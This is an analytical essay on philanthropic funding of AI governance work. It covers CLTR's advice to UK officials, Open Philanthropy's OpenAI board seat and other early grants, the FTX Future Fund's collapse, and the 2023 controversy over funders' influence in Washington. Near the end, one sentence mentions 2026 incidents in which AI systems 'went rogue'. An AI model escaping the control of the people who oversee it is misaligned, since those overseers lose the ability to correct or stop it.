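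The fund also planned to consider a larger grant in its next round if CLTR still needed the money. Some of Tallinn's later giving may therefore have replaced grants others would have made. It can't have replaced many grants from this fund, which held only about $2.3 million for all its grantees.

Larger donors arrived after 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* records $769,000 from the institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. When Open Philanthropy gave its £4 million in 2024, it also offered to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024). A matching offer is a sensible precaution for a funder that does not want a grantee to depend on it.

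### Writing for officials

CLTR relied on academics for much of its expertise. Its first large report was *Future Proof* (2021), by Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had written a book on threats to humanity's survival. Three specialists contributed to the chapter on AI: Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung, who then worked at OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board.

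The report suited readers preparing a budget. Ord and colleagues rated how much attention the government was already giving each subject on a traffic-light scale, and gave AI amber. They then proposed actions for the next 12 months, many with a yearly cost that officials could include in the coming Spending Review. COVID-19 had cost Britain more than £300 billion in 2020 alone, so proposals costing tens of millions looked cheap.

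The report covered AI alongside biological risk and general risk management. This helped because an official who thought human-level AI was science fiction had just lived through a pandemic, and could agree that the government prepared badly for rare disasters. Better preparation would help with AI too. One proposal, at £8.3 million a year, included a Chief Risk Officer for the government and the "three lines" model that many companies use, in which some staff manage a risk, others oversee how they do it, and an independent group checks that the arrangements work.

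CLTR also contributed to reviews that the government had already begun, when officials were looking for advice. Mercer signed a joint submission to the planned National Resilience Strategy, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, with Ord and CSER's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh. CLTR's *Our Work* (2024) lists evidence to a review of Britain's computing needs in August 2022, and sets of proposals on AI, biosecurity and risk management that September. On 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, CLTR submitted evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into the governance of AI.

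By then CLTR had grown. It announced that Whittlestone would join in March 2022 to lead its work on AI, and that it expected to have six staff by the summer (reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*).

### What CLTR asked for and what it got

Ord and colleagues warned about deliberate misuse of AI, accidents, and slower changes such as power becoming concentrated in a few companies. They added that a human-level AI whose aims differed from people's would be an extreme risk in itself, and cited a survey in which scientists' median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2040.

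Two government documents followed within a year: the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published that September, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). The table compares them with *Future Proof*'s main AI proposals.

| Proposal, June 2021 | Cost a year | Government commitment | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI | £600,000 | Monitor progress more precisely and look ahead for safety problems (2021) | Close |
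| Bring in technical experts, as TechCongress does in Washington | £1.5 million | Evaluate the government's technical expertise (2021) | Weak |
| Free computing power for safety research and other socially useful work | £35 million | Review the country's computing needs (2021) | Weak |
| Test AI systems for flaws throughout their use | £200,000 | Set up a centre to assess AI systems' vulnerabilities (2022) | Fairly close |
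| Keep AI out of nuclear command systems | Not given | Keep human political control of nuclear weapons (2022) | Weak |

Ord and colleagues also wanted the Ministry of Defence to change its definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition required something close to human understanding, so no weapon under development could have met it. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee was still urging the government to adopt a workable definition.

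The government was more willing to monitor and assess than to fund large new programmes. But cost was not the only obstacle, since a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command would have needed little money.

### A sentence about general AI

Supporters of CLTR credit *Future Proof* with a passage in the National AI Strategy. The government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with broad human-like abilities whose aims conflict with people's. It also promised to work with leading researchers on preventing catastrophic risks. These commitments were unusual in 2021, and *Future Proof* had appeared three months before the strategy.

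But several others could have been responsible. The government thanked the AI Council, an official panel of experts, for its "central role" in gathering evidence for the strategy. The council had published 16 recommendations in January. Ord had personally advised the Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office. When the strategy came out, he and Ó hÉigeartaigh issued a joint statement on behalf of their two universities' centres rather than CLTR. They welcomed the strategy, asked the government to fund its promises and offered their help. Tallinn had also given $171,000 to a group of parliamentarians concerned with future generations, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

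Three months is a short time to influence a national strategy, unless the people drafting it saw the advice before it was published. Early drafts of the strategy could help show whether the report influenced it. If a draft from May 2021 already contained the sentence, the published report did not inspire it, although private advice from CLTR or its contributors might have.

In March 2021, before the report was published, the government's Integrated Review of security and foreign policy called for better preparation against "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats". The report can't have caused this important change, which Ord and colleagues quoted as an encouraging sign. Some officials already wanted the change CLTR was supporting, which made its work easier but makes its contribution harder to measure.

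### Inside the defence drafts

There is better evidence of influence on the defence strategy of June 2022. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues reported that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts and had been discussing with the ministry how to limit the risks. They listed commitments they thought reflected their recommendations, starting with a promise to consider "extreme and even existential risks".

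In that promise, the ministry's undertaking to "maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats" repeats the National AI Strategy word for word, so whoever commented on the defence drafts probably didn't supply the phrase. But the reference to extreme and existential risks is an addition, and "extreme risks" is CLTR's usual name for its subject. We would expect such an addition if advisers had persuaded officials to extend the borrowed sentence, though an official who had read Ord's book might have added the same words.

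CLTR also shares the credit with others. Of the seven people who wrote the article that refers to "our recommendations", five worked at CSER, one worked at GovAI, and Whittlestone had been at CLTR for only three months. The ministry had also worked on its ethical principles for AI with a government data ethics unit (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence*, 2022).

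On nuclear weapons, the ministry promised to keep human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This wording does not rule out the systems that Ord and colleagues wanted to exclude. It is closer to a recommendation from the American National Security Commission on AI, which *Future Proof* quoted in a footnote, that only humans should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Whittlestone and colleagues did not include the nuclear promise among the commitments that reflected their advice.

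They also objected to the strategy's emphasis on speed. The ministry wanted to adopt AI "at pace and scale", but they thought testing methods were not ready and some uses would require patience. They again asked for the three-lines model, and also for a panel of advisers on extreme risks.

CLTR's record on general resilience is harder to separate from its allies'. Maas, Cooke and other Cambridge researchers sent the government their own evidence for its resilience strategy in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (2021). Ó hÉigeartaigh signed both that submission and the one with Mercer, and Whittlestone co-wrote the Cambridge one. An official who acted on the advice might not have remembered which organisation it came from. In spring 2024 CLTR was briefing the Labour Party, then in opposition, on the three-lines model, so it had evidently not yet won the argument for it.

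Founders Pledge has given CLTR more credit. It says in a profile, partly reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, that the Ministry of Defence adopted many of CLTR's recommendations and that others appeared in the 2023 Biological Security Strategy. It links to articles by CLTR for both claims, so a donor who relied on the profile would be relying largely on the grantee's account.

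### Did this groundwork lead to the Frontier AI Taskforce?

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce and, that November, the AI Safety Institute. This was by far the most important step Britain had taken on AI safety, so CLTR's early funding would look like a bargain if the taskforce would not have been created without it.

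ChatGPT was the obvious trigger, but people in other rich countries were using it too, so it can't by itself explain why Britain moved faster. Britain also had a Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, who was interested in technology and wanted the country to lead on AI safety. It had Google DeepMind in London, and in May Sunak met the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ian Hogarth, the investor the government chose to lead the taskforce, had publicly warned of a race towards "God-like AI" that April, and none of these people needed CLTR to tell them that AI mattered.

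The taskforce's design is not evidence of CLTR's influence either. The closest proposal in *Future Proof* was to spend £600,000 a year on tracking AI progress, which Ord and colleagues suggested an existing body might do. CLTR's later paper with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS and CLTR, 2023) came out in August, too late to influence the decision. According to CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023), the two organisations judged in that paper that Britain was not resilient enough to the risks of AI. By CLTR's own assessment, then, the strategies of 2021 and 2022 had not yet done enough.

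CLTR more plausibly helped by making officials familiar with the subject. Those who had already written about general AI in a national strategy could take a sudden request from the Prime Minister more seriously, and they knew which researchers to call. Some of those researchers later joined the effort, including Leung, who had ties to both GovAI and CLTR.

The taskforce would very likely have existed without CLTR. A fair guess is that CLTR raised the chance of such a body existing by the end of 2023 by one or two percentage points. It may have had more effect on whether officials considered catastrophic risks alongside more familiar concerns such as bias, but nobody has published evidence of this. An evaluator could interview the civil servants who prepared the proposal and ask whose papers they consulted.

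### From advice to campaigning

CLTR's access grew after 2023. In spring 2024 it was advising the science department on regulating advanced AI and writing the department a paper on how AI companies should manage risk. It sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of long-running risks and joined a round table with the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, before an international AI summit in Seoul. In September 2025 it published a report on AI emergencies.

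This shows that officials valued the advice, though not that they followed it. It also shows that the Centre kept its access after AI safety became fashionable, when it had larger competitors and a minister could have turned to many better-known experts.

By 2026 one of CLTR's tasks was to defend Britain's existing AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge gave it $100,000 for polling and communications, arguing that political support for these institutions had weakened under the current government. CLTR's newsroom had placed stories in *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*, and CLTR was coordinating messages with other pro-safety organisations.

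Public campaigning can help when a government has lost interest in a subject, because ministers who have little reason to read briefings on it may still respond to voters. But they may be less willing to show CLTR their drafts if it might criticise them in the newspapers. Founders Pledge described the work as defending institutions during a narrow period of political weakness, and a donor should ask how CLTR will protect its access to ministers while campaigning.

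### What cheap access can buy

An organisation like CLTR needs to do much less good than CSET to justify its funding. Based on what each received before 2023, CLTR would match CSET's return per dollar with about a twenty-fourth of the benefit. The policies it called for, such as monitoring AI progress and testing military systems, also have fewer ways to backfire than chip controls do.

The earlier illustration of credit shows how much this matters. There, a grantee that made a policy five percentage points more likely contributed 10 units at 60:40 odds. If the odds that the same policy is good were 90:10, a single percentage point would contribute

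0.01 × [0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (−1,000)] = 8 units.

A small group with a modest effect on a safe policy can therefore do nearly as much expected good as a larger group with five times the influence on a doubtful policy.

However, it is uncertain whether access does more good than harm. When judging a different applicant, Max Daniel, who served on the EA Infrastructure Fund's committee, thought it was often impossible to tell whether helping a particular institution make better decisions would be good for the world. His example was making the American defence department better at forecasting AI. The same doubt applies to helping Britain's defence ministry use AI responsibly, because good safety advice may make the ministry confident enough to adopt AI sooner. Daniel was more optimistic about people who spent years learning one policy area and its institutions, which describes Whittlestone's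 career fairly well.

The $4 million also understates what CLTR's work cost, because its advice to officials relied on research at Oxford, Cambridge and GovAI that other donors had paid for. The same money would have bought much less in a country that had no such researchers, or whose government was not reviewing its security, resilience and AI policies all within about two years. Before funding a similar group, a donor should find out which decisions are coming up and whether the founders know the officials responsible and have specific advice ready.

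The donor should also ask the group to keep dated copies of every comment it sends on a government draft. The copies can stay private for as long as the officials wish. Keeping them takes almost no work, and an evaluator could later use them to check which changes the group had asked for before they appeared in the final text.

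## The rest of the early portfolio, including grants that disappointed

CSET, GovAI and the Washington fellowship are the early grants people still discuss, so they are a sample biased toward successes. The 37 grants Muehlhauser listed in 2020 are a fairer sample, because he published the list before anyone could know how most of them would turn out. Seventeen of them were made that year. Open Philanthropy said its spending on AI governance varied greatly from year to year, depending on how much time its staff had and which opportunities they happened to find.

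The list leaves out amounts, but separate notices give them for many of the grants.

| Type | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's founding grant | 1 | $55 million |
| OpenAI, with a board seat | 1 | $30 million |
| Other think tanks, consultancies and policy forums | 12 | $2.6 million for nine of them |
| University research on AI governance | 7 | $1.2 million for four of them |
| An individual researcher and a scholarship programme | 2 | Not given |
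| Organisations with several interests | 14 | £14.9 million for two grants to the Future of Humanity Institute |

The 14 broad grants went to groups such as the Future of Life Institute, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. For 11 of these grants, Open Philanthropy guessed that less than 35 per cent of the money went to governance.

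Besides those to CSET, 21 grants went almost entirely to governance. Thirteen of them totalled about $3.9 million, or one-fourteenth of CSET's founding grant. Including the other eight would narrow the gap somewhat. The grant closest to CSET's in size went to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy put governance's share of it at 35 to 90 per cent, or $10.5 million to $27 million. Even the lower figure is more than twice the total for the 13 small grants.

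### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory little more than a year old. It had asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a bigger proposal, under which it would give $10 million a year for three years and Karnofsky would join the board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it would receive no shares and that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy.

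Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. It also distrusted plans for more than ten years ahead, and thought working closely with a leading laboratory would help it react to whatever happened. Its forecast of OpenAI's importance was excellent.

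The funder was less sure that OpenAI's approach was safe. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, which Open Philanthropy thought might either reduce or increase the risks. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, though it expected some later. Its confidence in them was not fully independent, because two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant.

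Critics objected at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement more than the money, since a funder known for worrying about AI was now publicly supporting a company that built it.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He wanted to encourage research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy said it would review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly after three years, and would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. It has not published an answer. Defenders of the board seat say Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety, but that they can't give examples because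 of legal restrictions.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before CSET, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. In 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The original non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the corporation's directors.

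Open Philanthropy's three-year grant had ended well before the crisis, so the crisis is only indirect evidence about the grant. It did show how little influence a board seat gave by then. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not make the decision last because the staff and investors wanted him back.

Whether the grant did harm depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI already existed, and its first backers had pledged up to $1 billion, so it might have looked for investors sooner. On that view, the grant bought influence without speeding up AI, and perhaps delayed OpenAI in seeking commercial funding. The opposing view is that this kind of research depends on luck, and each extra million pays for more attempts. If so, the grant could have helped OpenAI get a little sooner to the results that attracted Microsoft, leaving everyone less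 time to prepare.

The acceleration was probably slight, since $30 million is tiny beside the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested by 2023, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. But more than nine years later, nobody has publicly shown that the grant had any benefit, so it is still unclear whether it did more good than harm. A funder offered a similar seat should settle beforehand what it can publish, and should ask who will fill the seat when the first occupant leaves.

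### Twelve hours of AI for government staff

The Wilson Center's AI policy seminars were a much cheaper bet. Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for a series in 2018, hoping to inform decisions in Washington and find experts who could become influential. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* records a $368,440 renewal, and Open Philanthropy added $496,540 later that year for more seminars. The work grew into a training programme for congressional staff and other policymakers, for which Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* records another $2,011,251.

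Open Philanthropy renewed its funding in 2020 partly because the seminars might make AI policy more prominent in Washington. A year earlier, it had listed attention to AI among the dangers of founding CSET. The two positions are compatible if better-informed attention is safer, but Open Philanthropy did not explain how it weighed them.

The Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* describes six two-hour sessions on Friday afternoons, free to mid-level and senior staff from Congress and the executive branch, who took separate courses. Participants learned what machine learning is, how neural networks work and who the main developers are, and did some computer exercises. From 2024, people who had attended at least five sessions could apply for an advanced course, which in spring 2025 included a session on AI safety and security.

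The Wilson Center says that more than 1,200 government staff have taken its technology courses since 2016. That total includes people who studied subjects other than AI or attended before the first grant. If Open Philanthropy's money had trained all of them, it would have cost about $2,700 per person. If it trained a quarter of them, the cost was about $11,000 per person, and the cost of funding one Washington fellow would still have covered 17 people. Twelve hours of teaching are worth far less than a year's work by a specialist, but the people taught already had jobs in government and many would stay.

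The host then lost almost all its staff. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Wilson Center, which Congress had chartered in 1968, to do only what the law required, and Elon Musk's cost-cutting team arrived soon afterwards. Reuters reported on 3 April that the centre had put about 130 people on leave and would keep only five (*Trump administration shutters DC foreign policy think tank Wilson Center*, 2025). The third session of the advanced AI course was due the next day. The centre cancelled its planned events, according to Bravender's *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank* (2025).

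It resumed some work that September, with a smaller staff and a narrower focus. In late 2026 the Wilson Center's *Staff Team* page listed nine employees and a consultant, none with a technology-related job title.

The centre's Kennan Institute, which studies Russia, did better. It had an endowment that the centre kept separate from its other programmes' money. The New York Times' *Dismantled by DOGE, a Foreign Policy Center Finds New Life* (2025) reports that the institute took the endowment with it and became an independent non-profit with half its former staff. The AI courses had grants that ran for a few years at a time. Nobody could have been expected to predict in 2018 that the government would dismantle the centre, but a funder can ask any host what a programme would own if it had to leave.

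The courses look like a modest success. They probably did more good than harm, because basic technical knowledge is useful to an official whichever policy turns out to be right. No published study shows whether attendees made different decisions afterwards.

### Two researchers at one think tank

The think tank CNAS appears four times on the list. Two of the grants supported Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary whose *Technology Roulette* warned against caring too much about technological superiority. In 2017 Open Philanthropy paid $260,000 for him to finish a manuscript, hold a workshop and give about four speeches, some to military audiences. After the report came out, Open Philanthropy gave another $400,352 for him to present its ideas to American officials and to security leaders abroad.

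Open Philanthropy used the report to help justify founding CSET. The report's influence on policy is harder to find. Four years after the second grant, Jake Sullivan made it official policy to seek the largest possible lead. Persuading officials to take accidents more seriously is unlikely to do harm, and the warning may have affected some who never said so. But the visible result is one good report whose message the White House did not follow.

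The other two grants were smaller still and supported Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher. Open Philanthropy paid $24,350 to explore possible projects, and its *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* records $116,744 in October 2020. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists $5.1 million over three years from July 2022, more than 200 times the exploratory grant, and Good Ventures lists a later renewal of $8.3 million.

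A planning grant is a cheap way to find out whether a researcher has a project worth funding, and this one seems to have worked. CNAS later published work including the estimates of chip smuggling described earlier. Scharre also became an influential supporter of licensing for developers of advanced AI. Readers will count that in the grants' favour if they think licensing would make AI safer, but not if they think it would mostly protect the biggest companies.

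### Testing AI for the Pentagon

In 2020, better safety testing was one of the few goals Open Philanthropy was confident in. Engineers can check ordinary software against the rules its programmers wrote, but a deep-learning system learns its behaviour from data, so they can't check it in the same way. It may pass its tests and still fail in conditions the testers didn't think of.

Open Philanthropy paid WestExec, a Washington consultancy, $540,000 to write and distribute a report on how the Defense Department should test such systems. That was $90,000 more than it gave GovAI for general support in the same year. The report came out in 2020, with the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy as its lead author. Open Philanthropy later sponsored a related National Academies study of machine learning in systems where a failure can kill people, but the study's committee could only describe research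 needs, not make recommendations. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon changed its testing as a result of either project.

As with CLTR's advice to Britain's defence ministry, better testing might lead the armed forces to adopt AI sooner, but poor testing would not reliably hold them back.

Two planning grants from the same year have left outsiders even less to examine. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $30,751 for Andrew Lohn to explore methods of assuring AI. Lohn published a paper on the subject in 2020, but the funder also lists a separate grant to him, so it is difficult to say what the RAND money added. Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition* reproduces the notice of a $67,000 grant to that centre, at Stanford University. That grant led to a second, of $365,361, from Open Philanthropy for a study of imaginary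 crises involving AI and strategic stability, meaning how safe nuclear rivals feel from attack. If such exercises work, most of the benefit is in what the participants learn, so an evaluator would have to interview them.

### A funder that moved fast

In 2022 another large funder faced the same uncertainty about policy and spent much faster. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened the FTX Future Fund that February. By September it had committed about $160 million for work on the long-term future, more than CSET has received from Open Philanthropy in total. AI policy's share is unclear because the fund grouped AI policy with technical AI research.

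FTX collapsed in November, and investigators found that Bankman-Fried had defrauded its customers. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024) reports that some of the fund's grantees had made decisions based on promised money that never arrived. Others had to return money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can reclaim certain past payments for its creditors. Effective Ventures, which then hosted GovAI, agreed to pay back nearly $27 million.

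Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees stranded by FTX's collapse and funded some of them. But its own available assets had fallen by about half during 2022, and it had paused new commitments on catastrophic risks until early 2023. ChatGPT came out within weeks of the collapse, so AI policy groups had lost one major funder and were waiting for another just as governments began to want their advice.

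Berger admits that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, and was very wrong. When the fund disappeared, he more than halved his estimate of future spending on catastrophic risks. His rule of thumb is that a 1 per cent fall in a field's funding makes the next grant about 1 per cent more cost-effective, if funders support the best projects first. By that reasoning, Open Philanthropy's next dollar became more than twice as valuable. The organisation also raised its standard for these grants, partly to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" Berger saw in some of that period's giving.

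The collapse shows that a rich donor's promise of future funding is risky to rely on. A grantee that hires people on the expectation of next year's instalment depends on the donor's business as well as on its own work. The collapse does not show that the Future Fund chose badly, since fraud at the exchange would have ended it however good its grants were. It also does not show that moving quickly worked, because few of the grants ran as planned.

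### A cautious tally

This section and the accounts of CSET and GovAI give enough history to judge 15 of the 37 grants, at least roughly. The amounts cover only the grants on the list, not renewals after 2020.

| Result so far | Grants | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large success | CSET; Dafoe and GovAI | 4 | $56.2 million |
| Modest success | Wilson Center; Danzig; Scharre | 7 | $2.1 million |
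| No visible effect on policy | WestExec; RAND; Stanford | 3 | $0.6 million |
| Possible harm | OpenAI | 1 | $30.0 million |
| Not judged | All others | 22 | |

By number of grants, this record is better than a funder would predict if it expected most of its grants to fail. But "large success" here means that a grant built something lasting that officials or researchers use, which is an easier test than changing a policy for the better. GovAI also needed later grants to meet this definition.

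Measured by money, the record depends almost entirely on the grants to OpenAI and CSET, and the modest successes make almost no difference. About a third of the $89 million went to OpenAI, which is listed under "possible harm". If the chip controls did harm and CSET helped bring them about, its founding grant belongs there too, and the share under "possible harm" rises to 96 per cent.

Berger is more positive about the early work as a whole. He thinks that without it, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help in 2023, and governments would have acted more slowly. The careers of people from CSET and GovAI support the first claim. The second is plausible, but it is a funder's opinion of its own grants.

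The evidence is thin even for the grants in the table. Most of it comes from grantees' accounts of themselves or from the funder's notices, which describe what a grant was for but seldom what came of it. A private briefing that changed an official's mind would be listed here as having no visible effect. The 22 grants without a judgement could change the overall assessment, and they are probably not a random selection, since successful projects tend to leave more public evidence. The list may also omit some spending, because Open Philanthropy says it does not usually publish contracts like the one under which it paid WestExec.

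## Political costs: disclosure, dependence on one funder, and backlash

A policy grant can achieve its purpose and still create opposition to the cause. On 13 October 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which treated Open Philanthropy's separate bets as one influence network. Horizon fellows, whose salaries Open Philanthropy largely funded, were working for the senators who led on AI legislation. Open Philanthropy had also paid to found CSET, supported researchers at CNAS and given OpenAI $30 million.

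Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET and now ran RAND, could decide how to spend both grants. That September he became one of five trustees of a body that oversees Anthropic.

The critics Bordelon interviewed accused the network of conflicts of interest, of hiding its funding, and of drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing.

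### Conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Open Philanthropy's people also had close ties to the companies that Congress was considering regulating. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and Karnofsky was married to its president. OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

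Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, called it "misguided" to think money motivated the funder or its grantees. He said the OpenAI grant had bought no shares and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, he transferred his stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

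These are good answers to the suspicion that someone was trying to get rich, but they do not remove the conflict of interest. A director has duties to a company whether or not he owns shares in it, and Muehlhauser was also choosing who got funding to study how governments should regulate such companies. A charity that receives the shares has more to give away if Anthropic does well, and a funder in that position may find it harder to conclude that Anthropic is part of the problem.

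RAND's reply has the same weakness. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". But Matheny had recommended to a House committee that Congress license advanced AI, so he was advising on rules for a company he helped to oversee. Horizon answered that it did not direct fellows to particular offices. That fairly describes how placements work, but Stretton objected to the subjects fellows worked on.

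The critics' theory about who would profit is weaker. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few others could meet the requirements. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones. Levine was right about start-ups with modest models, which would escape the rules, but Raji was right about those trying to catch up with OpenAI, because they would face costs that OpenAI could more easily afford. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to require licences, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them that June, because licensing "looks like picking winners".

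### Who knew where the money came from

David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought Open Philanthropy's use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask its role. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the arrangement "kind of hidden". Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that the funder was "covertly wielding influence" (*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*).

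The evidence for deliberate concealment is weak. The fellowship's original title included Open Philanthropy's name, and the funder published the grant for the first cohort. Horizon listed its fellows online with their previous employers, which is how Politico learned that Senator Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI. Horizon also had an ordinary reason to exist, since the programme needed a legal entity that could pay salaries.

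Both organisations were less open when Politico asked questions. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Their statements that nobody screened fellows for their beliefs were also hard to reconcile with the fellowship's 2021 selection criteria.

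The most awkward evidence concerned RAND. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in another philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Hiday said this was because the document was not yet final. That would justify keeping a draft within RAND, but it does less to justify withholding this one from the public after Alstott had given it to the people he hoped to persuade.

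Officials could also mistake several grantees for independent sources. Alstott and CSET's Dewey Murdick testified together before a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, and Open Philanthropy had funded both their employers. CSET said it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. CNAS said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources, and RAND said its rules stopped any funder from influencing its conclusions.

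Nobody has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy dictated a conclusion to any of them. RAND's claim to independence is the easiest to believe, because the federal government supplies more than half of its funding. CSET's is the hardest to test, since one funder had provided more than four-fifths of its donations. But a donor can also influence a debate by supporting people who already share its concerns. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems, which an official who knew about the common funder could take into account.

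### Did catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Raji worried that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from biased AI systems, misinformation, and threats to copyright and privacy. Congress might not deal with both sets of concerns. Venkatasubramanian said people in Washington expected legislators to consider a technology once and then lose interest.

Hiday replied that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. This is true, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about legislators. CSET answered that some of its researchers emphasised harms AI was already causing, which is accurate and more relevant. Levine said that many of the funder's grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. The early portfolio supports his claim, but the fellowship's original criteria do not.

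Later events do not fit the idea of a single chance very well. The Senate's AI forums of 2023 produced no meaningful legislation the following year, so a law on catastrophic risk did not displace a law on bias. By October 2026 politicians were debating both kinds of harm. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in the same week that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI over harm to children and that a new federal task force had commissioned a report on AI risks, including loss of control. Venkatasubramanian's description of catastrophic risk as "speculative science fiction" also became harder to defend after a series of incidents that year in which AI systems went rogue.

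Raji was right, however, that the two sides had very unequal resources. In September 2023, groups including Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union held their own Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, but they had no comparable network of fellows. Open Philanthropy helped determine which experts were available when senators sought advice, though it did not cause the other groups' lack of money.

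### From a newspaper story to Senate inquiries

Politicians soon used the reporting in ways its critics would not have wanted. RAND was affected first, and some employees feared that it had become a vehicle for effective altruist ideas, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an interview with Bordelon. That December, House members warned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about scientific merit and transparency, as it planned to work with RAND on AI safety. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* quotes an AI policy professional who said many people were asking how RAND could take Open Philanthropy's money and still win government funding.

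In July 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four agencies whether people on outside payrolls were carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). His letter to the National Science Foundation cited Bordelon's investigation in a footnote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

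In September Cruz demanded documents from RAND about its part in drafting the order. His letter, also released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), listed the funder's grants, Horizon's fellows and Matheny's seat at Anthropic. It wrongly described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Cruz presented AI safety as a continuation of the Biden administration's efforts against misinformation, which he called censorship. He used reporting that featured Raji's criticism to argue that government should do less, although she had wanted Congress to do more about misinformation.

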